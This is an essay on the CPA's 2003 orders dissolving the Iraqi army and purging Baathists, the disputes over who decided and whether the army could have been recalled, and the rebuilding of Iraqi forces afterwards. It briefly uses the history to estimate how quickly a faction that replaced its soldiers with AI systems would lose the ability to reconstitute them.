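# The dissolution of the Iraqi army in 2003 and the difficulty of rebuilding a dismantled security force

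## What was dissolved in Iraq in 2003, and what a security force consists of

In May 2003 the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), the American-led administration that governed Iraq after that spring's invasion, issued two orders against the people and institutions that had kept Saddam Hussein in power. Order 1, of 16 May, barred senior members of his Baath Party from public employment. Order 2, of 23 May, abolished the army, the intelligence services and the defence ministry. L. Paul Bremer, the CPA's American administrator, signed both, though participants still dispute who decided to disband the army. Iraq then spent more than a decade rebuilding its security forces. How long after dismissing such forces can a state still bring them back?

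A political faction that replaced its soldiers and police with AI systems would face the same question. If the machines failed or someone else took control of them, the faction would have to find the people it had dismissed or train new ones. Iraq and comparable cases give some basis for estimating how quickly it would lose the ability to do so.

### Saddam Hussein's forces in early 2003

Saddam kept several forces with separate chains of command so that no general could easily turn the whole military against him. He gave key commands to relatives and members of his Tikriti clan, many of them barely competent as soldiers, and forbade the regular army and the Republican Guard to deploy inside Baghdad. *Why the Iraqi Resistance to the Coalition Invasion Was So Weak* (2007), by Stephen Hosmer of the American research organisation RAND, describes these arrangements, drawing mainly on interviews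 with senior Iraqi officials and interrogations of them. The force sizes below are Western estimates from the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq's Prewar Military Capabilities* (2005).

| Force | Approximate size | Who served and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| Regular army | 300,000–350,000 | About two-thirds conscripts; five corps across the country |
| Republican Guard | 60,000–70,000 | Mostly career soldiers; defence of Baghdad, Tikrit and other strongholds |
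| Special Republican Guard | 15,000 | The regime's most loyal supporters; protection of the president and control of central Baghdad |
| Air defence force | 15,000 | Missile and anti-aircraft gun crews |
| Intelligence and security services | 100,000 or more | Overlapping agencies that watched the population, the army and each other |
| Fedayeen Saddam | 30,000–40,000 | Paramilitary fighters with close ties to the regime |

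The Baath Party also had a militia of its own.

Any discussion of recalling the army depends heavily on the share of conscripts in it. Most of the lower ranks served for only 18 to 24 months, according to Fox News' *Fast Facts*, so the army lost little experience when it lost a man halfway through his term. If two-thirds of the regular army were conscripts, it had between 100,000 and 117,000 career soldiers. Adding the two Guards brings the total to between 175,000 and 200,000. That agrees well with the CPA's announcement in June 2003 of continued pay for about 200,000 regulars and single payments for 300,000 conscripts and reservists, as RFE/RL (2003) reported. There were therefore about 200,000 long-serving soldiers, well short of the 400,000 or 500,000 reached by counting everybody in uniform or on the reserve list.

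The regular army was also under strength. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an Iraqi infantry division had 14,100 men on paper before the 1991 Gulf War, but real divisions never matched their official tables. Before the 2003 invasion, Stars and Stripes' *A look at Iraq's military capabilities* put the average division at about 10,000 men, with some infantry divisions below half strength and many lacking reconnaissance, medical or military police units. Brookings' *Who Will Fight for Saddam* predicted that the 11 infantry divisions would collapse early and that the six armoured and mechanised ones would hold somewhat longer. Any estimate of what Iraq lost in May 2003 has to be based on the army's actual condition rather than its official tables.

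The figures for the secret services are much less reliable, and the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA) abolished these services without knowing how many people worked in them. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the Special Security Organisation, which guarded Saddam and watched the other services, at 2,000 to 5,000 men. The papers in the CPA's *Saddam's Services* (2003) give figures from 1,500 to 35,000. In one of them, an email of 1 September 2003, more than three months after Order 2, a CPA official answers a question from Walter Slocombe, the CPA's chief security adviser, about how big the services had been. The official's information was about two years old. It put the main intelligence directorate at roughly 4,000 people and included no figure for the internal security directorate or military intelligence.

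### The text of Order 1

Order 1, *De-Ba'athification of Iraqi Society* (2003), issued by the Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), sorted people mainly by party rank. Members of the Regional Command, branches, sections and groups (*firqa*, the lowest of these levels) lost their public posts and could not hold another. Under a separate rule for managers, the CPA would interview everybody in the top three layers of every ministry, state corporation, university and hospital, and dismiss any full party member. The Middle East Institute takes this to mean full members of any rank. The Iraq Inquiry, the British public inquiry into the war, equates "full" members with the top four ranks, but that reading would make the management rule almost redundant, since those people had already lost their jobs.

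The number of people this removed is uncertain. The Washington Times (2003) quoted an American official's figure of up to 30,000, while *US Blunders in Iraq* gives up to 85,000. The lower figure is for "top members" of the party, so the management rule may explain some of the gap. The Washington Times reported a few days later that the ban did not cover some 1.2 million ordinary members. The administrator could also grant exceptions case by case.

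Order 1 did not single out soldiers, but it affected a particular group of officers. A CPA briefing among the *Saddam's Services* papers counts about 6,200 military men at the *firqa* level, most of them between lieutenant colonel and brigadier general, and describes them as "acknowledged and respected as leaders". In most armies, officers of these ranks command battalions and brigades or run their headquarters.

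### The text of Order 2

Order 2, the Coalition Provisional Authority's *Dissolution of Entities* (2003), abolished institutions outright. Its annex covers:

- the ministries of defence, information and military affairs;
- the Iraqi Intelligence Service, the National Security Bureau, the Directorate of National Security, the Special Security Organisation and the presidential bodyguards;
- the army, air force, navy and air defence force, both Republican Guards, military intelligence, the Al Quds Force and the Emergency Forces;
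- the Fedayeen Saddam, the party militia and two smaller paramilitary bodies;
- the presidential offices, the Revolutionary Command Council, the National Assembly, the state youth organisation, the security courts and the National Olympic Committee.

Every organisation subordinate to these was also dissolved. The regular army was added to the list late. Bremer's draft of 10 May, attached to *Proclamation on Dissolved Institutions* (Bremer, 2003), named the two Guards but covered the army only as a body under the defence ministry. Slocombe's draft of 17 May did the same. The draft dated 20 May named the army.

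Order 2 cancelled all ranks and titles, released conscripts from service and dismissed all employees, effective 16 April. It provided for a termination payment but did not set the amount, which a policy paper Bremer circulated beforehand had put at about one month's pay. Existing pensions would continue, but under that paper dismissed soldiers could not claim new ones, however long they had served. Senior party members would get nothing, and the order treated everyone ranked colonel or above as a senior party member unless he proved otherwise. After violence at demonstrations over pay in Baghdad, the CPA replaced the single payment with continuing pay for regulars, which it announced in June.

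The order also announced a New Iraqi Corps, "professional, non-political, militarily effective, and representative of all Iraqis", with procedures for joining to follow. Former soldiers below the rank of colonel could apply, but according to Bremer's policy paper there would be few places, especially for officers. In June, Slocombe said the target was one division of 12,000 men within a year, equal to 6% of the regulars then on the payroll. Order 22, listed in the Coalition Provisional Authority's *CPA Official Documents*, gave the New Iraqi Army its legal basis in August.

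The annex lists neither the ordinary police nor the Interior Ministry. Bremer's draft of 10 May had included the ministry, but by 19 May he had changed his mind. He explained in a memo that the ministry oversaw the police, "which we are using to help restore order", along with customs and, "incredibly, the sewer system". The Iraq Inquiry confirms that both the police and the ministry survived. It also quotes Bremer's 2007 assessment that the police had "proven unreliable" and that Iraqis mistrusted them.

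### Dissolution, purge and demobilisation

Dissolution legally abolishes a security body and ends the service of all its members. A purge removes members selected by rank, party or suspected disloyalty, but the body keeps its units, files and procedures. In an ordinary demobilisation, a force releases soldiers at the end of a war or a term of service. It keeps a serving core and a record of who has left, and it often has the right to call them up again.

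The police and the civilian ministries were purged, but the army was dissolved. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, only about 7,000 Iraqi soldiers surrendered in 2003, against 80,000 in 1991, and coalition forces captured some 13,800. Far more took off their uniforms and went home without any organised demobilisation, so most of the army was already absent when Bremer signed Order 2. At least in law, the absent soldiers still had a rank, a unit and a duty to return until the order ended all three.

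Reconstitution means rebuilding a force so that it can carry out its tasks after dissolution or a long decline. A demobilised army can expand around the core it kept, and a purged one has to replace its commanders, but after a dissolution the rebuilders have only scattered individuals and whatever records and equipment looters left.

### What a force consists of

A security force consists of people, their skills, organisation and material. An infantry battalion is small enough to show each of these separately. In most armies it has between 500 and 1,000 soldiers, divided into three or four rifle companies, a company with heavier weapons such as mortars, and a headquarters. A battalion of 700 might, for example, have orders to seal off one district of a town before dawn, search the houses and leave with its prisoners.

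The battalion needs several hundred people who are present, fit and willing to go. After a dissolution, this number falls as former members age, get injured, emigrate, find better jobs or resent their dismissal. The recall pool consists of those who are still fit, competent, willing and trusted enough to serve again, and it is always smaller than the number of former members still alive.

The soldiers also need individual skills. A rifleman has to clear a room without shooting the soldier next to him, a mortar crew has to hit its target, and a medic has to stop bleeding in the dark. Manuals cover a good part of this. The rest is tacit skill, which people gain through practice and cannot fully write down, such as a sergeant's sense, from the way a street has emptied, that somebody is waiting at the end of it. People take both kinds of skill with them when they move, and the CPA's planners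 relied on that. Under the outline attached to *Recommendations concerning Dissolution of Entities and Payment Policies* (Slocombe, 2003), army medical staff could move straight into civilian health agencies.

Organisation is harder to see and does not transfer in the same way. It consists of units, routines, records and trust between ranks. For the cordon to close, four companies must arrive by different roads at about the same time. Staff officers have to plan the routes, allot radio frequencies, send fuel and water to the right places and arrange for somebody to receive the prisoners. They manage it in one night because they have done it before, with the same forms and colleagues. A company commander who finds a gap in his part of the line has to report it at once, and he will do so only if he expects his colonel to send help rather than punish him.

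Institutional memory is what an organisation knows through its people, routines, records and working relationships. No single member holds all of it. If the 700 go their separate ways, each takes his own part with him, and none of them can run the cordon. The Coalition Provisional Authority gave some weight to this in *Implementation of De-Ba'athification Order No. 1* (2003), its rules for exceptions to the order, which required a review committee to consider whether a party member still had the support of his colleagues and the respect of his subordinates.

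The old Iraqi army was not strong in this respect. Hosmer found that senior officers routinely misled Saddam about the readiness of their troops because they were afraid, and a commander who cannot trust the reports he receives can make much less use of his staff. The dissolution therefore destroyed less working organisation than it would have in an army whose officers reported honestly.

Material means rifles, trucks, radios, fuel and barracks, and Iraq lost nearly all of it. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that Iraq had between 1,800 and 2,000 working tanks before the war. *Iraqi Military Reconstruction* reports that about 18 remained after the regime fell, along with a few artillery pieces. Of the four components, material is the one money can replace most directly, although crews then have to learn the new equipment.

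Suppose somebody has kept the battalion's complete roll and, two years after its dissolution, telephones every man on it. Perhaps 400 of the 700 agree to come back. The colonel is under a political ban, two company commanders live abroad, and the mortar platoon has plenty of men who can load but nobody who can direct fire. The 400 are worth much more than 400 recruits, but they will not be a battalion until they have officers they accept, a working headquarters and some months of exercises together.

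In May 2003 the CPA chose to bring back people and their skills without restoring the organisation. Slocombe's outline allowed the coalition to hire former soldiers as individuals, for example as security guards, but not as "reconstituted old units". In a memo of 19 May, Bremer warned that payments would be late because, unlike at most civilian ministries, the CPA had no staff lists for the dissolved bodies and no contact with their administrators. Slocombe proposed to build a database from the soldiers' applications for termination pay.

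## What participants and inquiries say about the decision and its effects

Ten weeks before Bremer signed Order 2, the American government had decided to keep the Iraqi army. In *Orders of Disorder*, an article for Foreign Affairs, Graff (2023) uses memoirs, archives and interviews with a dozen former officials to trace how that changed. In March 2003 the National Security Council (NSC), where the president meets his senior advisers on defence and foreign policy, considered what to do with Iraq's forces after the war. Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, presented the case for keeping the army, which had transport, bases and skilled people that the reconstruction would need. The planners expected tens of thousands of Iraqi soldiers to surrender, as they had in 1991, and meant to put the prisoners to work.

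Jay Garner, the retired general who headed the first occupation administration, told reporters on 11 March 2003 that keeping the Iraqi army would avoid putting so many jobless men on the street. According to Fred Kaplan's 2007 article in Slate, the National Security Council agreed unanimously the next day to disband the Republican Guard, recall the regular soldiers and reconstitute their units after checking their loyalties. Three to five divisions were to form the core of a smaller army. Garner wanted to bring back everyone from lieutenant colonel down, vet the colonels closely and take "maybe just one or two" generals. The Pentagon had lined up an American contractor that had helped rebuild Croatia's army in the 1990s.

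The mass surrender did not happen. Most soldiers went home, looters stripped their bases, and on 17 April General John Abizaid, deputy commander of American forces in the region, reported that no organised Iraqi units remained. A week later Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, told Garner that Bremer would replace him. While preparing for Baghdad at the Pentagon in early May, Bremer and Slocombe decided to build a new army from the ground up. By Bremer's account, Rumsfeld approved an outline on 9 May. On 14 May, two days after landing in Baghdad, Bremer ordered Americans to stop negotiating with the Iraqi military, as James Pfiffner reports in *US Blunders in Iraq*.

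Bremer sent Rumsfeld the final draft on 19 May. On 22 May he sent President George W. Bush a three-page letter, mentioning near the end that he would dissolve "Saddam's military and intelligence structures", and told the National Security Council the same thing by video link. Graff writes that Bush was silent for about ten seconds and then said, "Jerry, you're the guy on the ground." Bremer signed the order the next day.

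When the dismissed soldiers demonstrated for pay, the CPA still had no reliable record of the army's ranks. In mid-June, about three weeks after the order, an aide, Meghan O'Sullivan, brought Bremer a spreadsheet that set out the army's structure. Payments began in July, with a monthly stipend for all officers except the top generals. In an oral history that ADST, an American association that interviews former diplomats, began recording in 2008, Bremer said the stipend was twice the officers' pension under Saddam. The protests quickly died down once the money arrived. Bremer told Graff that it had been a mistake not to announce the pay together with the dissolution.

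### Who decided

The participants disagree about who was responsible, and most of them have a reputation to protect. In a newspaper article, *How I Didn’t Dismantle Iraq’s Army* (2007), Bremer maintained that top civilian and military officials had considered the decision carefully and none had objected. Pfiffner collected statements that contradict this. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, was out of town, and nobody consulted him. General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could not recall a "robust debate", and his deputy, Peter Pace, said that nobody had asked the chiefs for advice. When Powell asked Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, what had happened, she said she had been surprised too.

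Bremer wrote that Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who commanded the coalition's forces in Iraq, "received and cleared the draft order". McKiernan called this "absolutely false" and said he had never seen the order. Slocombe's covering memo of 17 May 2003, written before anyone had to defend the decision, fits neither statement. According to the memo, McKiernan had reviewed the drafts and discussed many aspects of them but "did not formally comment". The draft order of that date did not yet name the regular army, so McKiernan may well be right that he never saw the final text. But he had notice of what was coming, because the payment outline in the same package included the armed forces among the bodies to be abolished.

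RAND concluded that officials made the decision to dissolve the army in Washington in early May, before Bremer left for Baghdad. The Iraq Inquiry quotes this finding in *Security Sector Reform*, alongside an American inspector general's statement that Slocombe drafted the order. Graff writes that the order took its final form in Baghdad. These accounts are compatible, since Bremer and Slocombe were still in Washington in early May and worked on the wording for the next two weeks.

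Pfiffner infers that Vice President Dick Cheney most likely made the decision. He bases this on the silence of White House staff and on George Tenet, the director of the CIA, who wrote that Bremer had told Garner the decision came from "above Rumsfeld's pay grade". Tenet's story is second-hand, and officials keep quiet for many reasons. Kaplan had made the same guess three years earlier, but Pfiffner cites him, so the two do not corroborate each other. The documents and Graff's interviews support an account in which Bremer and Slocombe proposed the dissolution, Rumsfeld approved it and Bush let it stand, while most of the NSC learned of it too late to object. Bush later told a biographer that the policy had been to keep the army intact and that he could not remember how he had reacted to the change.

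Memoirs and interviews are useful for establishing who attended a meeting or sent a draft, especially if a dated paper confirms it. They also deserve some trust when a witness admits a fault, as Bremer does over the pay. They are much weaker evidence of whether a colleague agreed. Slocombe remembers settling small changes of wording with the Pentagon over a shaky satellite link, and he told Graff that an official who concurs with a text doesn't necessarily think it is a good idea but "can't say they didn't know about it". The participants can only offer opinions on what a recalled army would have done, and by 2007 each of them had a strong interest in one answer.

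### Whether the army could have come back

Bremer argued against recalling the army because American soldiers would have had to go into the villages and force the men to return, at a time when the coalition could not even secure Iraq's borders and there was nowhere left to house the returning men. He told ADST that most of the army's roughly 315,000 enlisted men were Shia draftees, whose mainly Sunni officers regularly beat, tortured and even killed them. He said the men had taken their rifles home, many after wrecking their barracks. Lieutenant General Jonathon Riley, a British officer who helped to train the new army, agreed, telling the Iraq Inquiry that by the time of the order "the army had disbanded itself".

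Bremer considered the political objection to recalling the army even stronger. Saddam's army had used chemical weapons against the Kurds in the 1980s and had helped crush the Shia uprising of 1991. According to Bremer, the Kurdish leaders Masoud Barzani and Jalal Talabani told him that the Kurds would secede if he recalled it, and Shia leaders suspected a plan for "Saddamism without Saddam". He is the only witness to these conversations in the published accounts discussed here, but the fears behind them are easy to believe.

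Peek (2023), a former State Department official, argues in *Should history rethink Paul Bremer's role in the Iraq war?* that the two orders helped persuade the Shia majority not to rebel, and that the United States could not have won a war against a general Shia revolt. He gives no evidence that Shia leaders would have acted differently without the orders. They also had another reason to cooperate. Byman (2008) notes in *An Autopsy of the Iraq Debacle* that they understood majority rule would let them dominate Iraq.

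Bremer can point to one actual recall, in the spring of 2004, when American Marines fighting in Fallujah brought back a brigade of the old army under its former general. Several Iraqi ministers resigned or threatened to, and by Bremer's account the whole brigade joined the insurgents once it was in the city. The episode shows how badly a recall could go after a year of occupation, in a city where insurgents were already fighting the Marines. It is weak evidence of how a recall would have gone in May 2003, when the insurgents were few and disorganised.

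Garner's staff interpreted the empty barracks differently. From June 2002 American aircraft had dropped leaflets urging Iraqi soldiers not to fight, with a promise, Pfiffner reports, that those who obeyed could serve again after Saddam. Franklin Miller, who handled defence policy on the NSC staff, summed up the message for Graff as "Go away, and we'll call you back". In Baghdad, Colonel John Agoglia told Slocombe that the Iraqis had done exactly what the Americans asked and were now waiting. James Clad, an American official who worked in Baghdad that spring, quotes a Republican Guard corps commander, Raad al-Hamdani, in *Wasting the Golden Hour in America's Iraq Meltdown*, published in The National Interest. Al-Hamdani regarded the leaflets as a "battlefield promise" and a matter of honour.

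Colonel Paul Hughes, one of Garner's aides, had been negotiating with Iraqi officers about the army's return. Garner remembers that about 40,000 soldiers were ready to come back, and Tenet cites intelligence estimates that most of the army could have returned within two weeks. According to Pfiffner, 137,000 men had registered by mid-May, about 36% of the 385,000 people he counts in the armed forces. If nearly all of them were long-serving soldiers, they would make up just over two-thirds of that group of roughly 200,000. The enlisted men registered largely for a $20 payment, a large part of their yearly income, so some would presumably have taken the money and stayed at home.

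Both sides also say Abizaid agreed with them. Bremer wrote that in April 2003 Abizaid had favoured a new army open to vetted veterans. Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, later the senior American commander in Iraq, remembered that Abizaid had sounded out former generals, received a positive response and planned to recall whole units. When Abizaid told Bremer in October that he had "always thought this was not a good idea", Bremer answered that it was the first he had heard of it. Colonel Michael Barron, an adviser to Garner, told Pfiffner that Garner and Bremer had argued heatedly over both orders in May, which would mean Bremer had already heard objections from Garner.

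Much of the dispute over whether the army could have been recalled arises because the participants are talking about different people. Clad, who thought the dissolution a terrible mistake, accepts that the conscripts had disappeared. When he and Hughes talked on the palace roof in April, they were discussing the officers, most of whom were coming into Baghdad in good order and waiting for instructions. Bremer says a great deal about the conscripts but very little about whether the officers would have reported for duty. A general call-up of conscripts would probably have failed, while a call to officers and other career soldiers would probably have drawn a large response. But the Kurdish and Shia objections applied mainly to the officers. The new political leaders could most easily have accepted the conscripts, who were the least willing to return.

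The two plans were more similar than the dispute suggests. Garner would have left out nearly all the generals, and the CPA was prepared to admit officers below the rank of colonel, so both would have taken vetted men from the middle ranks. Garner wanted these men at once and in their existing units, while the CPA would admit them individually to a force of 12,000 men in its first year. Bremer says that the old army had some 12,000 generals, as many as the new division had places of any kind. Coverage, the share of leadership posts in a new force that the recall pool could fill, was therefore not a problem in 2003, at least in numbers, but trust and working units were scarce.

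Bremer's instruction of 14 May stopped Hughes's negotiations nine days before the order dissolving the army. The negotiations could have shown how many officers would actually turn up and whether any soldiers would follow them.

### How de-Baathification worked in practice

Graff traces the draft of Order 1 to the Office of Special Plans, a Pentagon unit of about 15 people that worked mainly on Iraq and Iran. Feith gave it to Bremer on 9 May and assured him that the other departments had cleared it, but Abram Shulsky, who ran the unit, told Graff that there had been no "real interagency process". The draft would have removed the top three layers of the party and left the fourth to be decided case by case, but the order that Bremer signed a week later removed all four.

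Garner and the CIA's station chief in Baghdad, Charles Seidel, went to Bremer's office to protest. Garner remembers Seidel warning that there would be 50,000 enemies in the city before sunset. In Pfiffner's version, Seidel said 30,000 to 50,000 Baathists would go underground by nightfall. Byman links almost the same words to the dissolution of the army. Several people evidently remembered such a warning, but neither the number nor which order prompted it is certain.

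The American military had expected a purge of the top two levels of the Baath Party, about 6,000 people. Bremer told ADST that the de-Baathification order affected about 20,000, the top 1% of the party. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) puts the number at 50,000, and Pfiffner gives a range of up to 100,000, including 40,000 schoolteachers who had joined the party to keep their jobs.

Participants usually describe the pre-war plan as much milder than the order, but this is hard to confirm from their numbers. Larry Di Rita, an aide to Rumsfeld, remembered a plan to remove "something like the top one-and-a-half percent". Kaplan reports that NSC staff estimated that about 5% of the party would have to go. If Bremer is right that the party had about two million members, 1.5% would be 30,000 people and 5% would be 100,000, the top of Pfiffner's range for the order itself. The plan's procedure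 may still have been milder, since in Kaplan's version even the leaders could appeal.

The effect on the ministries is also in dispute. Pfiffner reports that the Health Ministry lost a third of its staff, including eight of its twelve most senior officials. Bremer replies that ministers and their deputies had fled before Baghdad fell, and that experienced career officials kept every ministry running. He thinks the real obstacle was these officials' fear of taking initiative, which they had learned under Saddam. Both accounts can be true of different ministries. Bremer also cites polls in which about 95% of Iraqis approved of the policy, but public approval is not evidence that hospitals kept their managers.

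Clad describes a method that relied less on party rank. Simon Elvy, a British adviser at the Planning Ministry, asked senior staff to list the people others in the building feared. He then asked employees nobody had listed about the names that appeared most often. He found and dismissed secret policemen the party criteria would have missed. By Clad's account, the ministry then resumed its work. The method depended on a small institution where people knew each other and were willing to talk, and it would have been much harder to use on an army of several hundred thousand.

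Bremer at first kept the power to grant exemptions from de-Baathification for himself. He then passed the process to an Iraqi commission, which was soon controlled by Ahmad Chalabi, an exiled politician with close allies in the Pentagon, and his supporters. Slocombe told Graff that they used it to get rid of people such as "school superintendents in mid-size cities", and that the CPA should have foreseen the settling of scores. In April 2004 Bremer publicly admitted that officials had applied the policy "unevenly and unjustly". He later told ADST that he should have given the work to a panel of non-political Iraqi lawyers. Bremer's and Slocombe's criticism of how the policy worked is credible because both still defend the policy itself.

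In January 2008, the Iraqi parliament replaced the de-Baathification rules with the Accountability and Justice Law. The law made many former Baath Party members at the *firqa* level eligible to return to public service and gave pensions to more of those who remained excluded, but party rank was still the main criterion for eligibility. Anyone who first became eligible under the new law had been out of public service for more than four and a half years.

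### The dissolution and the insurgency

Most experts regard the dissolution as one of the worst mistakes of the occupation, according to World Politics Review's *The Realist Prism*. How much of the insurgency it caused is less clear. Byman describes several ways it could have contributed. Embittered officers were free to lead a revolt, young men with military training were free to join one, and both groups knew where to find large stores of weapons. The coalition lost a force that could have guarded towns and supplied intelligence. Sunnis, who had dominated the officer corps, lost one of the few institutions where they could have expected to keep their influence.

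Byman also cites one reporter in Iraq who found that many insurgent recruits in Fallujah were unemployed former soldiers or security men, and another who called professional officers the "backbone" of the insurgency. Such reports give no proportions, but if even one in a hundred of Pfiffner's 385,000 servicemen had joined, the insurgents would have gained almost 4,000 trained men. By comparison, Byman puts the number of foreign jihadists in Iraq at slightly more than a thousand as late as 2006.

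Larger totals are less helpful. An American official told a contributor to The Foreign Service Journal, "That was the week we made 450,000 enemies on the ground in Iraq." That figure includes every soldier, even the conscripts who had already gone home and did not want to return. Pfiffner's total for Order 2 includes 285,000 people from the Interior Ministry, which the order left in place.

The dissolution may have increased the violence, but it cannot have started it. On 28 April, almost four weeks before Order 2, American soldiers killed 15 Iraqis in Fallujah, and during May gunmen in Ramadi regularly tried to shoot American soldiers from passing cars. Attacks on coalition forces rose from several hundred in June to about a thousand in November, and American deaths in hostile incidents rose from 15 to 58. But over the same months American units raided homes and made mass arrests, the electricity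 supply remained poor, and the CPA postponed the return of sovereignty, any of which could have caused part of the increase.

The stipends are a partial test of whether officers joined the insurgency mainly because they had lost their income. If they had, attacks should have slowed after the payments began in July. The payments ended the street protests, but attacks kept rising. Conscripts received only a single sum and may have remained poor, but most were Shia, and the early insurgency had little support outside the Sunni community. Officers therefore seem more likely to have joined because they lost rank, influence and a future career than because they lost pay. Bremer similarly argues in his own defence that the officers who fought did so because they rejected the new political order.

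Hendrickson and Tucker (2005) argue in *Revisions in Need of Revising* that critics have made too much of individual mistakes. In their view, the invasion itself created most of the armed opposition, which would probably have appeared even if the Americans had used milder tactics or a different political strategy. They doubt very much that a reconstituted Iraqi army could have contained the disorder, because nobody has explained who would have commanded it, what it would have done or whose side it would have taken.

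Byman calls the dissolution clearly a mistake. He thinks the Americans could have removed the most senior commanders and called the rest of the army back to its garrisons, which would have kept many young men off the streets. But he doubts that any single change of policy would have dramatically altered the first months of the occupation, because Sunnis had lost power and could not regain it through elections. He quotes the Iraqi politician Ali Allawi, who believed that Sunni Arabs would have been equally hostile to any coalition policy except a return to the old order.

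The two analyses differ mainly over whether a recalled army would have been reliable. Byman assumes that most of it would have obeyed the coalition and fought Saddam's loyalists, while Hendrickson and Tucker doubt it. Neither view rests on much evidence, for the same reason that the recall dispute remains open. Byman reasons through alternatives, which cannot show how large an effect the dissolution had. To estimate that, one would want to compare districts where many dismissed officers lived with otherwise similar districts where few did, before and after May 2003.

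RSIS's *Where Did ISIS Come From?* quotes Ahmed Hashim, an academic specialist, who holds that the dissolution was "absolutely critical" in turning low-level violence into a full insurgency. The weaker claim that it made the insurgency larger and better led is much easier to support. Some Sunni revolt would probably have occurred anyway.

### Former officers and the Islamic State

Some writers link the decision to the rise of the Islamic State, the jihadist group that captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014. Zinn (2016), in *Consequences of Iraqi De-Baathification*, argues that the two orders left a security vacuum in which an insurgency grew and prepared the way for the group. Peek mentions "good evidence" that former soldiers and members of the regime's elite helped create the group, but does not say what the evidence is.

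Former Iraqi officers held senior military posts in the group, and their training was valuable to it. Craig Whiteside and Truls Tønnessen, who have both studied the movement's history, reject the conclusion that Baathists created or controlled it. They stress its roots in the jihadist organisation that Abu Musab al-Zarqawi led in Iraq after the invasion, and argue that former officers served as committed jihadists rather than agents of the Baath Party. On this view, the officers' presence helps explain the group's military skill but does not show that they set its aims.

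Eleven years passed between Order 2 and the fall of Mosul, a period that included a sectarian civil war, the American withdrawal and the war in Syria. The dissolution made trained officers available to any armed group that wanted them, but it cannot by itself explain why the Islamic State was in a position to use them in 2014.

Several years after the invasion, Clad worked through back channels to draw dismissed officers away from al-Qaeda, which the same men had ruthlessly suppressed before 2003. The Americans evidently thought that at least some of them could still change sides. An officer who joins the insurgents harms the state more than one who retires or emigrates, because the new army must fight him as well as do without him.

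## How the new Iraqi forces were built, 2003 to 2026

In 2003 the occupation authority planned an army about a tenth the size of the old one. It would have three divisions of light motorised infantry, about 40,000 men including headquarters, who would be trained over two years and defend Iraq only against other states. The first budget was $173 million of Iraqi money, a little over $4,300 to recruit, train and equip each soldier. These figures come from *Hard Lessons* (2009), a history of the reconstruction by the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR), which audited American spending in Iraq.

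Major General Paul Eaton, the American in charge of the new army, arrived on 13 June 2003 with five staff members. His instructions consisted of 24 presentation slides. American planners had assumed that Iraq's government would keep running under new leaders. *The U.S. Army and the Battle for Baghdad* (Johnson, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) reports that nobody had told the U.S. military to plan for the government's collapse.

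Eaton's team first tried to bring back fairly senior officers, asking American commanders in July to find 45 former lieutenant colonels, who would have useful experience but might still accept Western methods. The men refused to serve without their old rank and pay, so the team sent them away and looked for majors instead. Even fit, competent former officers who can be reached may not return on the terms offered. Recruiting at lower ranks was easier, and three-quarters of the new force, including almost all its officers and sergeants, had served before.

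In August Rumsfeld cut the training period from two years to one. Jordan offered to help, and Eaton's team drew up a new schedule. Officers would retrain for eight weeks near Amman while coalition instructors taught sergeants at Taji in Iraq, and each new battalion would then train together for three months. The schedule allowed about five months to form a battalion, mostly from men already trained as soldiers.

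Order 2 had left the police in place, so their recall gives some idea of what a general call-up of the army might have achieved. Zorri (2025), in *Iraq's Unfinished War*, wrongly states that the CPA disbanded the police too. In June 2003 Bremer announced that policemen who did not return by 3 July would lose their jobs, and about 38,000 came back. A force that still existed could therefore recover tens of thousands of men within weeks. But the comparison is imperfect, because policemen lived near their stations and no Kurdish leader had threatened to secede over their return. Many policemen were also poorly prepared, and a year later only 6% of the police had completed an academy course.

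### The units that refused to fight in April 2004

Insurgent attacks increased during the summer of 2003, and American commanders wanted Iraqi help long before Eaton's battalions could provide it. In July they began raising the Iraqi Civil Defense Corps, a local force that answered to neither the new army nor any Iraqi ministry. It had 36,000 men in 45 battalions by April 2004.

Reported totals for all the Iraqi forces climbed as well. The White House counted 70,000 Iraqis on security duty in October 2003, and by spring 2004 the total was 200,000. According to SIGIR, no more than 5,000 of them, or 2.5%, had full training and equipment. Powell later complained that the Defense Department "kept inventing numbers" that rose by 20,000 a week, while Rumsfeld said the method of counting had changed.

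In April 2004 Sunni insurgents attacked coalition forces in Fallujah, Ramadi, Baghdad and other cities, and the Mahdi Army, a Shia militia, occupied Najaf and the Baghdad district of Sadr City. Many Iraqi units refused to fight, and some of their men helped the insurgents. Up to 12,000 members of the Civil Defense Corps, a third of the total, deserted within two weeks. The desertion rate reached 30% in the north-east and the south-central region, 49% in Baghdad and 82% in the west.

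Poor training probably explains why desertion was high everywhere, but it does not easily explain why the rate in the west was nearly three times that in the north-east. The west included Fallujah, where local recruits would have had to fight their own neighbours, so loyalty and fear seem more likely reasons. Police units also collapsed in Fallujah, Najaf, Karbala and Kut, so a force could fail this way without having been dissolved.

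### Expansion from 2005

After April the Americans and Iraq's new leaders agreed that the army had to be larger and ready to fight inside the country. Abizaid remembered Ayad Allawi, Iraq's interim prime minister, pounding on a table and demanding more soldiers. John Negroponte, the American ambassador who took over when the CPA closed in June 2004, moved about $3 billion from other projects, mainly to the army and police. General David Petraeus took charge of training both. SIGIR's *Learning From Iraq* (2013) puts total American spending on training and equipping Iraqi forces at more than $25 billion. Eaton's first budget was less than 1% of that, though it covered only the army.

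Recruitment accelerated in 2005 and again in 2007, when the army took in 14,000 men every five weeks. Gaub writes in *An Unhappy Marriage* (2016), a study of relations between Iraq's politicians and its army, that the armed forces quadrupled in six years to almost 200,000 people on paper, and that training usually lasted three to five weeks.

According to the Iraq Inquiry, veterans received three weeks of training. Recruits without experience received five weeks of basic training, which the trainers extended to 13 weeks in early 2007, and then three to seven weeks in a speciality. Gaub's figure therefore fits the veterans and the early basic course, but it understates new recruits' total training.

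Far fewer soldiers were on duty than were listed on paper. Knights (2016), in *The Future of Iraq's Armed Forces*, estimated the number on duty by multiplying the number of combat brigades by their average strength. His average for 2009 came from a survey of nearly forty brigades. His later averages are less reliable because they come from a smaller sample of units he visited and from conversations with commanders.

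| Date | Strength | What the figure counts | Training and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2003 | 40,000 | Planned army | Two years, soon cut to one; $173 million |
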